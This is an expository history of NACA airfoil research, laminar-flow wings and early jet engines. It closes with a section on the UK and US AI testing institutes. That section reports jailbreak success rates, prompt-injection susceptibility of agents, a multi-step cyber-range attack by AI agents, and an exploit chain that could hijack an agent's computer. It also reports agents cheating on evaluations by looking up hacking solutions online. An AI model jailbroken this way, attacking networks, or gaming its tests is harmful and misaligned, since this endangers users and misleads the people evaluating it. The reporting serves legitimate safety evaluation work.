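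The difference affected how thick designers should make a wing near the fuselage. If the older tunnel's results overstated the aerodynamic penalty of thickness, designers who relied on them were making the inner wing too thin, when a thicker section would have allowed a lighter spar.

As more results from the Full-Scale Tunnel agreed with flight tests, some of its supporters claimed that the older tunnel's data had little to do with flight and wanted airfoil data to come only from full-size wings. Jacobs's group did not deny their tunnel's faults, but replied that it was still the cheapest way to compare many related sections. The wing that Chance Vought built for the full-scale test of NACA 23012 had about 200 times the area of a standard model. Building and testing 78 wings of that size, one for each section in Report 460, would have been impractical.

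The reply was sound as long as the errors were about the same for every section. Jacobs and Abbott (1939) explain in *Airfoil Section Data Obtained in the N.A.C.A. Variable-Density Tunnel* that the staff had known of some consistent errors from the start. The staff had cared more about comparing airfoils than about absolute accuracy, and had not expected the errors to change the airfoils' ranking. But an error that grows with thickness does not cancel when a designer compares a thin section with a thick one.

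### The effective Reynolds number

Jacobs's answer to the problem of turbulence was to treat each test as if it had taken place in smooth air at a higher Reynolds number. Turbulence brings on the change in the boundary layer early, and so does a higher Reynolds number. He therefore multiplied the Reynolds number of the test by a turbulence factor and called the product the effective Reynolds number:

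Re(effective) = turbulence factor × Re(test)

The factor for the variable-density tunnel was about 2.6, the highest of any tunnel at Langley. Jacobs and Clay's *Characteristics of the N.A.C.A. 23012 Airfoil* gives an effective value of 8.16 million for a test at 3.09 million, which makes the factor 2.64.

The small aircraft from the first section has a wing with a chord of 2 metres and lands at a Reynolds number of about 2.7 million. Dividing by 2.64 gives about 1.04 million, the test Reynolds number at which the tunnel should reproduce the wing's maximum lift. The standard test at 20 atmospheres reached about three times that number, so the staff should have used about 7 atmospheres at the same air speed. A designer who read the standard curve without this correction would have been using figures for a much larger or faster wing, such as that of a twin-engined transport near its lowest speed.

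Drag needs a further correction, because turbulence moves the point where the layer changes but does not give the layer behind that point the lower friction of a higher Reynolds number. A standard formula for the friction coefficient of a turbulent layer on one side of a smooth plate is

C_f = 0.455/(log₁₀Re)^2.58

For both sides together, this gives 0.0073 at 3.09 million and 0.0062 at 8.16 million. The difference is 0.0011, the same amount that the NACA subtracted from its measured drag coefficients. That subtraction reduces the published minimum for NACA 0012 from 0.0083 to 0.0072.

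The method worked well for the maximum lift of the NACA 23012 airfoil. At an effective Reynolds number of 3.4 million, Jacobs and Clay report a maximum lift coefficient of 1.40 in the Full-Scale Tunnel and 1.43 in the variable-density tunnel. The difference is no larger than the estimated error of the full-scale measurement. The angle of zero lift was −1.2 degrees in both tunnels.

All of Langley's wind-tunnel groups soon adopted the effective Reynolds number, although Hansen describes its basis as a "slender empirical correlation". Agreement for one predictable airfoil section was encouraging, but it could not establish a rule for all of them. There was no strong reason to expect one factor to fit every airfoil, or to fit lift and drag equally well. For example, a thin section that stalls at the nose and a thick one that stalls from the rear may respond differently to turbulence.

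### Strings, wires and supports

To test whether turbulence explained the disagreement about drag, the NACA staff used a method much like Prandtl's wire. They put strings on the surface of the NACA 0012 airfoil in both tunnels to make the boundary layer turbulent at a chosen place. If turbulence in the stream had caused the whole difference, the tunnels should then have agreed much better. But the staff judged the remaining differences too large to blame on a poor turbulence correction.

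The other cause was the struts that held the wing, which changed the flow around it. Staff at the Full-Scale Tunnel first saw signs of this when they measured drag in two ways, with the balance and by surveying the wake, where the air has lost momentum. The two methods disagreed, and the gap grew with the thickness of the wing. The staff then added dummy supports and confirmed that the struts were responsible.

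The routine procedure in the variable-density tunnel already subtracted the drag of the struts themselves, including any change that the model caused in that drag. It missed most of the effect that the struts had on the drag of the model. To measure this, the staff tested each airfoil in three ways:

- They mounted the model on the usual struts.
- They left it on the struts and added special supports, which were wires at the wing tips and a rod near the trailing edge.
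- They removed the struts and held the model by the special supports alone.

The staff took the increase in drag from the first test to the second as the drag of the special supports. They subtracted it from the third result to get the drag of the wing without the usual struts, which they could compare with the ordinary test. The special supports had a large drag, so the answer was a small difference between large numbers. An earlier attempt on two airfoils, both 12 percent thick, had produced no definite correction. The staff succeeded this time partly because they had improved the balance.

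For five symmetrical sections, from 12 to 40 percent thick, the extra drag followed a smooth curve that started at zero for a wing of no thickness. It was about 0.001 at 12 percent thickness and about 0.002 at 25 percent. Jacobs and Abbott suggested it was mainly a buoyancy effect. If the struts make the pressure fall in the direction of the stream, the pressure difference pushes a model downstream, and a thick model has more volume for it to act on. Camber made no clear difference in three further tests, so Jacobs and Abbott used the same curve for all ordinary airfoils.

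### How far the published drag fell

The NACA corrected its drag figures in stages. Report 586, which appeared in 1937, dealt with the effective Reynolds number and the additional drag of the model's square wing tips. Jacobs and Abbott, whose own paper was Report 669, list the minimum drag coefficients before and after corrections of this kind. Some of the later values also come from new measurements:

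| Section | As first published in Report 460 | After correction for turbulence and wing tips |
|---|---|---|
| 0009 | 0.0074 | 0.0061 |
| 0012 | 0.0083 | 0.0069 |
| 0018 | 0.0108 | 0.0088 |
| 0025 | 0.0143 | 0.0119 |

Report 669 then corrected for interference from the supports and slightly changed the Reynolds number correction. Removing the interference alone lowers the minimum drag coefficient to about 0.006 for NACA 0012 and about 0.010 for NACA 0025. The published minimum for NACA 0012 had therefore been more than a third too high for smooth air at an effective Reynolds number of about 8 million.

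The measured drag added by thickness also fell. Thickening the section from 12 to 25 percent added 0.0060 to the drag coefficient in the original data, 0.0050 after the first corrections, and about 0.004 after the correction for the supports. For a 20-square-metre wing at 40 metres per second, the added drag is about 118 newtons by the original figures and about 80 by the corrected ones. Roughly a third of the apparent increase came from the way the NACA had tested the wings.

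After these changes, the two Langley tunnels agreed well on the drag of NACA 0009, 0012 and 0018. The agreement is good evidence that the staff had found a real error, because they had measured the interference inside the variable-density tunnel rather than choosing a figure that would make the results match. It is less convincing as a check on the turbulence factor, which had a weaker basis.

### The British and German checks

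Britain's NPL also tested models at high pressure, in its compressed-air tunnel. Its results agreed satisfactorily with the corrected American ones for the thick NACA 0025 airfoil, but not for the NACA 0012. The American drag coefficient for the NACA 0012 kept falling as the Reynolds number rose, while the British one stopped falling at the higher Reynolds numbers.

Surface finish may have contributed to the disagreement. Raising the air pressure in a tunnel raises the Reynolds number, which makes the boundary layer thinner relative to the chord, so a scratch too small to matter at low pressure can disturb the layer at high pressure. The British results included tests of a hand-finished model and a chromium-plated one, and pitting had already spoiled some of the NACA's models. But Jacobs and Abbott did not settle on a cause.

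They also compared the variable-density tunnel's results for four-digit sections with 2 percent camber to results from the 5-by-7-metre tunnel of the DVL, a German aeronautical research institute. Correcting for the supports brought the two sets of figures closer together, but drag again fell more slowly with rising Reynolds number in the DVL tunnel than in the variable-density tunnel.

This disagreement mattered most to the makers of large aircraft. A wing with a chord of 5 metres at 100 metres per second has a Reynolds number of about 34 million, four times the effective value in the standard test. Designers had to extend the drag curve well beyond the measurements, so the drag they predicted depended on which laboratory's slope they used. Jacobs and Abbott admitted that the foreign results cast some doubt on the NACA's formula for this extrapolation, but they had no better one.

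### What designers could still use

The corrections changed the choice of section less than they changed the predicted drag. For the 230 series, the thickness with the best ratio of maximum lift to minimum drag moved only from 9.5 to 10 percent of the chord. With a split flap, it moved from 11 to 12.5 percent. Beyond the best thickness, the ratio also fell less than it had in the old figures, so a designer who wanted a deep spar had less reason to avoid a thicker section.

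Comparisons between sections of equal thickness remained the most reliable. The NACA subtracted the same support interference from each section, so their order by minimum drag stayed much the same. The finding that moving the camber forward reduced the pitching moment also remained valid, since the new support correction dealt only with drag. Designers could still use the maximum lift measurements if they first matched the effective Reynolds number to that of the aircraft.

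Designers could not safely use the original drag figures to predict top speed or fuel consumption, or to estimate how much drag a thick wing root would add. The variable-density tunnel was also unsuitable for testing airfoils that needed a long stretch of laminar flow. Its turbulence would destroy that flow on the model, so such an airfoil might perform poorly in the tunnel but well in flight.

Jacobs and Abbott republished corrected data for about forty common airfoils and recommended them for immediate use. They did not expect further corrections to make the old tunnel's data fully satisfactory, and the NACA had already approved a new pressure tunnel with much smoother air.

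## Laminar-flow wings, wartime secrecy and the jet engine, 1935 to 1945

Eastman Jacobs wanted smoother air for testing a new kind of wing, whose boundary layer would stay laminar over half the chord or more. *Characteristics of Wing Sections at Subcritical Speeds*, by von Doenhoff and Loftin of Langley, explains the reason for this design. Engineers had compared the drag of ordinary airfoils at low lift with the friction on a flat plate and found that nearly all the profile drag was skin friction. The only way left to reduce that drag by a large amount was to replace turbulent flow with laminar flow.

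At a Reynolds number of 10 million, the friction coefficient for both sides of a plate is about 0.0060 if the boundary layer is turbulent and 0.0008 if it is laminar. If the layer stays laminar over the first 60 percent of the plate and then becomes turbulent, the coefficient is about 0.0032, a little over half the fully turbulent value.

### How falling pressure delays turbulence

Air touching a wing does not move relative to it, and the speed u rises with the distance y from the surface. Right at the surface, the friction between layers of air has to balance the change in pressure p with the distance x downstream:

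μ·d²u/dy² = dp/dx

If the pressure falls downstream, the curve of speed against height bends the same way throughout the boundary layer. If the pressure rises, the curve bends the other way near the surface and reverses farther out. Small waves grow much more easily in a layer with this reversal. A strong enough pressure rise also stops the slow air next to the surface, and the flow separates.

Researchers in 1935 still disagreed about what made a boundary layer turbulent, but both main theories implied that falling pressure would help keep the flow laminar. Falling pressure damps the waves in Tollmien's theory and counteracts the brief local separations that Geoffrey Taylor attributed to disturbances in the airstream.

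Pressure outside the boundary layer falls wherever the air speeds up. On NACA 0012 the air is fastest near the nose and slows over most of the surface. A designer has to move the wing's thickest part back to keep the air speeding up as far as the middle of the chord. The pressure then has to rise over a shorter distance to the trailing edge, and if it rises too steeply the flow separates there.

### A tunnel for ice

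In April 1935 Jacobs proposed a pressure tunnel with very little turbulence. Smith DeFrance, who ran the Full-Scale Tunnel, doubted it was worth the money. Theodore Theodorsen wrote that there was "no more need for airfoil testing" and that better theory would answer the remaining questions. Langley's engineer-in-charge, Henry Reid, turned the proposal down in May, and George Lewis in Washington agreed.

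That autumn Jacobs represented the NACA at a congress on high-speed flight in Rome, then visited Cambridge, where Taylor explained his theory and Melvill Jones told him that British flight tests had found laminar flow over the front of very smooth wings. Jacobs came home and campaigned for the tunnel. In his paper *Laminar and Turbulent Boundary Layers as Affecting Practical Aerodynamics* (1937), he noted that no equipment could study the problem at the higher Reynolds numbers of full-size aircraft.

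The NACA approved an "icing tunnel" on 28 May 1937. According to Hansen, the name was a subterfuge, because Lewis thought that congressmen would not see why low turbulence was urgent, whereas ice had caused many crashes and the airlines wanted help. Langley's technicians insulated the tunnel with kapok from old navy life preservers and cooled a tank of antifreeze with blocks of dry ice. On a hot day in 1938 they got some ice to form on an airfoil and ran a perfunctory series of tests. They then converted the tunnel to the low-turbulence research that Jacobs had wanted it for.

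### From the pressures to the shape

Theodorsen had published a theory in 1931 for calculating the pressures on an airfoil of known shape. A formula of Joukowski's turns the airfoil into a curve that is almost a circle. A second step turns that curve into a true circle, around which the flow is easy to calculate. At each angle φ on the true circle, a quantity ψ fixes the radius of the near-circle and ε gives the shift in angle between the two curves. The airfoil's coordinates are then

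x = 2a·cosh ψ·cos θ

y = 2a·sinh ψ·sin θ

where θ = φ − ε and *a* sets the scale. If ψ is 0.1 all the way round, the shape is an ellipse about 10 percent as thick as it is long. Varying ψ turns the ellipse into an airfoil.

Jacobs needed to work backwards from a chosen pressure distribution to a shape. He and his colleague Robert T. Jones spent a few days away from the laboratory working on the problem, but their method was too inaccurate. Harvey Allen's method failed near the leading edge. Members of the group asked Theodorsen's division for help and were told that even their statement of the problem was "mathematical nonsense". Theodorsen argued that the answers would be impossible shapes, such as figures of eight.

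In the spring of 1938 Jacobs's group found that they could change one of the functions in Theodorsen's theory by small steps until the pressures came out roughly right. Abbott, von Doenhoff and Stivers (1945), in *Summary of Airfoil Data*, describe a later and more accurate version:

1. The engineer chooses a trial curve for dε/dφ, the rate at which ε changes around the circle. The curve has to meet conditions that guarantee a closed, symmetrical shape.
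2. Integrating it gives ε, and a fixed mathematical relation then gives ψ.
3. From ε and ψ the engineer calculates the air speed at every point on the surface and compares it with the desired speeds.
4. Small changes in speed are roughly proportional to 1 + dε/dφ, so the engineer can see how to correct the trial curve.
5. After enough repetitions, the formulas for x and y give the airfoil.

Theodorsen was right that some pressure distributions do not correspond to any real airfoil. This procedure avoids the problem he raised because every trial curve already describes a closed shape, and the engineer only looks for the one with the most suitable pressures.

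### Half the drag, for authorized readers

Jacobs had a model made of the first promising shape and tested it in the new tunnel beside a conventional airfoil. The new shape had about half the drag. The gain varied with the design and size of the wing. In August 1939 Jacobs, Abbott and von Doenhoff (1939) expected only "a small drag reduction" from another group of airfoils, though these could also fly faster before compressibility caused trouble.

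The NACA sent out Jacobs's report in June 1939 as an advance confidential report, and it became public only in 1947, as *Preliminary report on laminar-flow airfoils*. Many other reports were also restricted at first and made public later. *A Flight Investigation of the Boundary-Layer Characteristics and Profile Drag* (1941), on a laminar section tested in flight, went at first to "an authorized group requiring them for the war effort", according to the notice on the later reprints. The public account of the NACA's work also had gaps, and Congress received a review of the "unreported war years" only in the NACA's *Thirty-second Annual Report* (1947).

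The secrecy was uneven. John Ide, who ran the NACA's Paris office, burned his copy of Jacobs's report before the Germans arrived in 1940. But the NACA had already announced in its annual report for 1939 that a new principle of wing design delayed turbulence and cut profile drag by about two thirds. An expert could guess a good deal from that. *On the Design of Airfoils* (Tani 1952), a translation of a Tokyo report of January 1943, started from the same reasoning about skin friction. Withholding the tested shapes probably gave American firms a lead of some years, since a rival who knew the principle still needed a suitable tunnel and a way to calculate the airfoils.

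### The Mustang in service

The North American P-51 Mustang was the first aircraft with an NACA laminar-flow airfoil, and Langley began helping with its flight tests in 1940. Its designer, Edgar Schmued, took unusual care to make the finished wing match the calculated shape. On other aircraft, overlapping metal sheets could add as many as four thicknesses of skin to the intended outline.

Even so, the wing did not perform as well in service as in the wind tunnel. Factories could not build wings as accurately as the polished models, and ground crews let the surfaces get scratched and dirty. George Gray, a writer who publicized the NACA's work, claimed that the flow stayed laminar over about the first half of the chord. But Hansen reports that Langley's engineers knew it stayed laminar in service only in a very small region near the leading edge.

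The Mustang's wing was still excellent at high speed, because this benefit did not depend on laminar flow. An ordinary airfoil speeds the air up sharply near its nose, so the flow there reaches the speed of sound while the aircraft is well below it. The new sections spread the acceleration along the chord, which lowered the peak airspeed over the wing. A few scratches could make the boundary layer turbulent but hardly changed the airfoil's overall shape.

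### NACA 65,3-218 and the 1945 summary

The NACA's first laminar sections, the 2- to 5-series, had another weakness. Some had very low drag when smooth but unusually high drag when rough, especially at higher lift. The 6-series that replaced them sacrificed some laminar flow to reduce this penalty. Its numbers describe how the air behaves as well as the shape. In NACA 65,3-218, a = 0.5:

- The 6 is the series.
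- The 5 puts the lowest pressure at five tenths of the chord, on the uncambered version of the section at zero lift.
- The 3 means that the pressure falls as intended on both surfaces for lift coefficients up to 0.3 above or below the design value.
- The 2 gives that design value, 0.2.
- The 18 is the thickness in percent of the chord.
- The last part describes a mean line that, in theory, carries a uniform load over the front half of the chord.

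A designer can therefore expect low drag at lift coefficients between −0.1 and 0.5 if the wing is smooth. The 600 kg aircraft with a 20-square-metre wing flies at a lift coefficient of 0.30 at 40 metres per second, which is well within this range. Below about 31 metres per second it needs a lift coefficient above 0.5, so it would lose this low drag when climbing at 25 metres per second.

A draughtsman cannot calculate the airfoil from this number with a simple formula, as was possible with a four-digit number, so designers needed tables. Abbott and colleagues supplied them in a confidential summary in March 1945. It covered thickness forms, mean lines, coordinates, measured lift and drag, and the speeds at which compressibility would begin to matter. It also included some older families so designers could compare them with the new ones. The summary was loose-leaf, and the NACA planned to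 send replacement pages as new data arrived.

The summary also gave a quick way to estimate the pressure at any point on an airfoil. The designer looks up how much thickness, camber and angle of attack each contribute to the local air speed, then combines the contributions. If the thickness makes the air flow at 1.15 times the flight speed, and camber and angle of attack contribute 0.05 and 0.10, the air moves at 1.15 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 1.30 times the flight speed over the upper surface and 1.15 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 1.00 times below. The pressure coefficient is 1 minus the square of this ratio, so it is −0.69 above and zero below. Designers can use these pressures to assess the wing's strength as well as its aerodynamics.

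Abbott and colleagues acknowledged that the new sections fell short of expectations in service. The sections had much lower drag "if, and only if" their surfaces were smooth and free of waves, and surface condition mattered at least as much as airfoil shape. In wind tunnel tests, von Doenhoff and Loftin found that the new sections had 20 to 50 percent less minimum drag than NACA 2415. They also showed that the laminar region on one 6-series section shrank at high Reynolds numbers, even on a smooth model, so designers of large, fast aircraft could not assume they would get the lowest drag measured.

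### The wing that nobody could explain

In 1937 the Consolidated Aircraft Corporation of San Diego was studying wings for long-range flying boats when a lone inventor, David R. Davis, offered it an airfoil. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* traces his idea to the shape of falling water drops. Vincenti's 1986 article *The Davis Wing and the Problem of Airfoil Design* connects it instead with the Magnus effect, the sideways force on a spinning body in a stream of air. Davis's equations had no valid basis in the physics of airflow.

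Davis had no wind tunnel, so he mounted his models above a board on the roof of a borrowed Packard and photographed the pressure gauges as the car sped. Testing every version would have taken the rest of his life. He later told a Consolidated engineer that he had sat in a chair for three days and decided to set the two constants in his equations to plus one and minus one.

Consolidated had the California Institute of Technology compare a Davis wing with a Consolidated design that used an NACA section. The Davis wing's lift rose 6 percent faster with angle of attack than that of the best wing the laboratory had previously tested. More usefully, it had about 10 percent less drag at the lift needed for long-range cruising. Clark Millikan, who reported on the tests, at first suspected a mistake. His staff measured the models again, polished the Consolidated wing to the same finish and repeated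 the tests, but the difference remained. Millikan could not explain it and worried that it might come from the small scale of the models, whose chord was shorter than usual.

Consolidated therefore had a repeatable measurement, no explanation for it and a clear warning about scale. It still chose the Davis section for the B-24, which became the most numerous bomber of the Second World War. If the wing caused 60 percent of the aircraft's drag in cruising flight, a 10 percent reduction in wing drag would have added about 6 percent to its range. That was a useful gain, and there was no sign that the section would be worse than the alternatives. The firm's internal records from those years no longer exist, so nobody can say how its engineers reached the decision.

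The later explanation is that Davis had designed a laminar-flow airfoil by accident. Euroavia Forlì-Bologna, an association of aerospace students, adds that the rougher production wings lost nearly all the benefit. The association is a weak source for the performance of real B-24s, but its claim fits what the NACA learned from the Mustang. A small, polished model is the most likely to keep its boundary layer laminar, so Millikan's doubts were well founded.

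The B-24's range does not prove that the airfoil worked, because the wing's high aspect ratio reduced drag by itself. The ratio was about 11.5, compared with about 7.6 for the B-17, and by Prandtl's formula that difference reduces the induced drag coefficient by a third at the same lift coefficient. Consolidated would have had this saving with any reasonable airfoil.

### Jet engines at Langley and Farnborough

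In 1923 the NACA published a paper by Edgar Buckingham of the Bureau of Standards, who calculated that a jet would burn about four times as much fuel as a piston engine and propeller at 250 mph. He assumed that aircraft would need machinery as heavy as industrial turbines. He also considered no higher speed, although a jet becomes more efficient as the aircraft flies faster. The fraction of a jet's mechanical energy that goes into moving the aircraft is approximately

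2/(1 + V_j/V)

where V_j is the speed of the jet and V that of the aircraft. For a jet at 2,000 feet per second, this is about 31 percent at 250 mph and 54 percent at 500 mph.

Langley accepted Buckingham's conclusion for years. When a navy officer proposed a gas-turbine engine in the late 1920s, two of the laboratory's engine specialists rejected it. Jacobs recommended "some simple tests" in March 1928, but Reid decided against them. Nobody at Langley reworked Buckingham's analysis for 500 mph until 1939.

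In 1926 A. A. Griffith, at Farnborough, proposed designing each blade of a turbine compressor as an airfoil. Existing compressors were inefficient because the air separated from their blades. He wanted a turbine to drive a propeller. Tests of a small model were encouraging, but Farnborough let the work lapse until the later 1930s. Griffith also gave an unfavourable opinion of the simpler jet engine that Frank Whittle, a young air force officer, proposed in 1929. Whittle ran his engine in 1937 with private backing. In Germany the aircraft maker Heinkel flew the first jet aircraft in August 1939, with an engine by Hans von Ohain.

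By then Jacobs was working on a different system, in which a piston engine drove a fan inside a duct and fuel burned in the air behind the fan. His test rig, the "Jeep", was built from a spare navy engine and cheap sheet iron, and burned three gallons of petrol a second. The combustion eventually worked well, but in March 1943 the army and navy refused to build an aircraft around the system, mainly because it was heavier and used more fuel than newer types.

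Hansen shows that secrecy made this failure worse. In April 1941 General Hap Arnold, the head of the Army Air Corps, learned in England that Whittle's engine was about to fly. He arranged to bring the design to America on condition that he kept it secret, and gave it to General Electric. In May 1942 the NACA heard only rumours of a "Buck Rogers" project at Bell Aircraft, which flew an American jet that October. Langley's engineers therefore spent about two years on a system that Arnold already had reason to think inferior.

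### The swept wing

Jacobs attended the 1935 congress in Rome at which Adolf Busemann presented the swept wing. The pressures on such a wing depend mainly on the part of the airspeed at right angles to its leading edge, V·cos Λ, where V is the flight speed and Λ is the angle of sweep. With 35 degrees of sweep this is 82 percent of the flight speed, so compressibility troubles begin at a higher speed than on a straight wing. Busemann was concerned with supersonic flight, which no aircraft of 1935 could approach, and Jacobs and the other American visitors did not pursue the idea.

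Albert Betz saw that sweep would also help just below the speed of sound, and his staff at the AVA tested swept models in 1939, but the results stayed secret. At Langley, Robert T. Jones independently worked out the advantage early in 1945, shortly before Allied investigators reached the German laboratories and found years of measurements. American manufacturers could then use the AVA's data.

### Did serving industry narrow the NACA's research?

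Roland argues in his history of the NACA that serving the existing industry narrowed the agency's research programme. Manufacturers wanted faster and safer versions of the aircraft they already sold. None sold jets, so none had reason to ask for jet research at an annual conference. A laboratory that judged its work by how useful it was to those firms had little reason to start any.

The NACA's defenders can answer that its choices were sensible at the time. In the early 1930s American airlines were trying to fly reliably at 100 to 200 mph, speeds at which jets were very inefficient. During the war the military set the priorities. Benjamin Pinkel, one of Langley's engine specialists, recalled that Lewis told the section heads in late 1942 that the war "would be fought with five reciprocating engines" and that work on jets could stop. Improvements to piston-engined aircraft helped the Allies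 far more than an American jet could have done by 1945.

The NACA also did research that industry had not requested. Jacobs pursued laminar flow on his own initiative, against the advice of senior colleagues. Farnborough did not have the NACA's close relationship with manufacturers. It had the better idea about turbines ten years earlier, but still let it lapse.

This defence is convincing for the 1920s and the war years, but much less so for 1935 to 1939. By then Jacobs had attended a congress on high-speed flight, and Langley had built a high-speed tunnel. An engineer could have repeated Buckingham's calculation at 500 mph in a few weeks, without a new tunnel or permission from industry.

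## Government AI institutes since 2023: what they have published that developers can use

In 1932 President Hoover tried to give the NACA's work to the Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST houses the US government's small centre for testing AI, and Britain has a larger institute for the same purpose. The two governments announced them in November 2023. Both bodies mainly test frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day. Most of these are large language models, programs that companies train on huge amounts of text and then equip to answer questions, write software or operate a computer.

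### Testing by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. In July 2026 the government moved it from the science department to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute does not approve or ban models, as Eastern Eye reports in *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. Under voluntary agreements, developers let it test their models before release.

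In September 2026 the institute wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, a model from the American company Anthropic. Press reports that month said the White House had asked Anthropic and its rival OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). A critic at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said Narayan's wider plans for AI safety that month contained "no new regulatory power" and no obligation on developers (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

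UK AISI is well funded compared with similar bodies. It has £360 million in government backing and roughly 100 staff, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express in May 2026. In October the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

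The American institute, now on its third name, began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators (MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*). In the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most of its published work carries the name CAISI.

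NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assessing foreign models. The center has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and has renegotiated its earlier ones, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Neither the companies nor other federal agencies have to act on its findings.

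CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts half of a two-year government loan, which brings CAISI's 2026 funding to $15 million, and puts the British budget at almost six times that. These comparisons imply a UK AISI budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

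CAISI has also lost much of its independence. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director after four days. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models, and in November it still had no permanent leader. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A House committee approved a bill in June that would establish CAISI in law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)), and the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a larger laboratory.

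The two institutes also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which CAISI's predecessor founded under a different name in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

### Thirty-two steps through a simulated network

UK AISI's best-known tests of finished models use a cyber range, a simulated computer network to attack. One range simulates a company's network, and the attack on it has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. Staff give a language model hacking tools and let it work alone, as an agent. They count the steps it completes within a fixed number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

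Folkerts, Payne, Inman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. UK AISI then put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through the same range in April 2026. The results show how much the score depends on both the model and the number of tokens:

| Model | Tokens allowed per attempt | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
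|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | about 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 22 |

Opus 4.6 completed about six more steps when given ten times as many tokens. If each further tenfold increase added another six, it would need several hundred times the larger token budget to finish. Mythos Preview finished the range in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate on this range could plausibly be from about 7 to 65 percent.

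The simulated network had no defenders, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The test therefore shows that Mythos Preview could take over a weakly defended network of this kind, but provides little evidence of whether it could do the same to a company with a good security team.

A developer can use such a result to decide who should have access to a model and how closely to monitor its users. Anthropic, however, had already decided not to release Mythos to the public when UK AISI published its findings six days after the announcement. A developer also cannot tell from the score which part of the training produced the ability, and so cannot use it to work out how to build the next model differently.

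### CAISI's test of DeepSeek

For its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), CAISI downloaded three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and compared them with American ones on 19 sets of test questions and tasks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

The largest differences were in security. When the staff used a common jailbreak, wording meant to get around a model's safety rules, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on.

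A company choosing a model can use these figures directly. They show DeepSeek that its safeguards are weak, but not which of the American developers' methods accounts for the difference. The comparison was also not disinterested, since CAISI's tasks include assessing the state of competition with foreign AI. CAISI later assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to NIST, and GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

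### Faults that the companies fixed

Developers have made more use of the faults the institutes find than of the scores. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (OpenAI, 2025) describes two security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined both flaws with an attack on the model itself could have taken control of that computer and acted as the user on other websites. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

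Anthropic (2025) gives a similar account in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The institutes' testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of forbidden requests. Anthropic says it restructured its safeguards to deal with the underlying weakness, because a patch for that one attack would not have stopped similar ones.

These are the companies' own accounts, and both had an interest in appearing cooperative. But both companies describe specific faults and changes, and the testers largely agree with them. Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team (the staff who attack models to find their weaknesses), told the New York Times that the companies "actually strengthen their system with us". His team had recently taken about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot.

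In December 2025 the government reported that the time UK AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way. Developers had their own reasons to improve their safeguards, so UK AISI can claim only part of the credit.

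CAISI's influence seems to have declined since OpenAI's account. Transformer reports that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and those Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found.

The institutes share much of what they find only with the developer of the model they tested, because details that would help other developers would also help attackers. A fix therefore usually helps one company, and a competitor with the same weakness may have to wait until testers find it in its own model.

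### Inspect

UK AISI has published the software it uses for testing, which any developer can use. It released Inspect, a free and open-source framework, in May 2024. An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts:

- The dataset contains the questions or tasks, usually with the correct answers.
- The solver determines how the model works on them, including the instructions it receives, the tools it can use and how long it may continue.
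- The scorer compares the result with the answer, runs a check on it or asks another model to grade it.

Because these parts are separate, a developer can run the same test on a new model by changing one setting, or give the same model better tools without changing the questions. Inspect can run an agent's commands in an isolated environment. It also records every message and action, so the developer can read what the model did if a score looks odd.

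Those records matter because agents sometimes get the right answer in the wrong way. CAISI's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* gives examples, including models that looked up solutions to hacking exercises on the internet. A tester who kept only the scores would have counted these attempts as successes.

There is good evidence that others use Inspect. A public collection of Inspect evaluations includes Google DeepMind's tests of whether a model can act stealthily or reason about its own situation. METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, moved its own tests to Inspect. A shared framework makes it easier to repeat someone else's test, but two laboratories can still choose different settings and get different scores.

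### The same model under different settings

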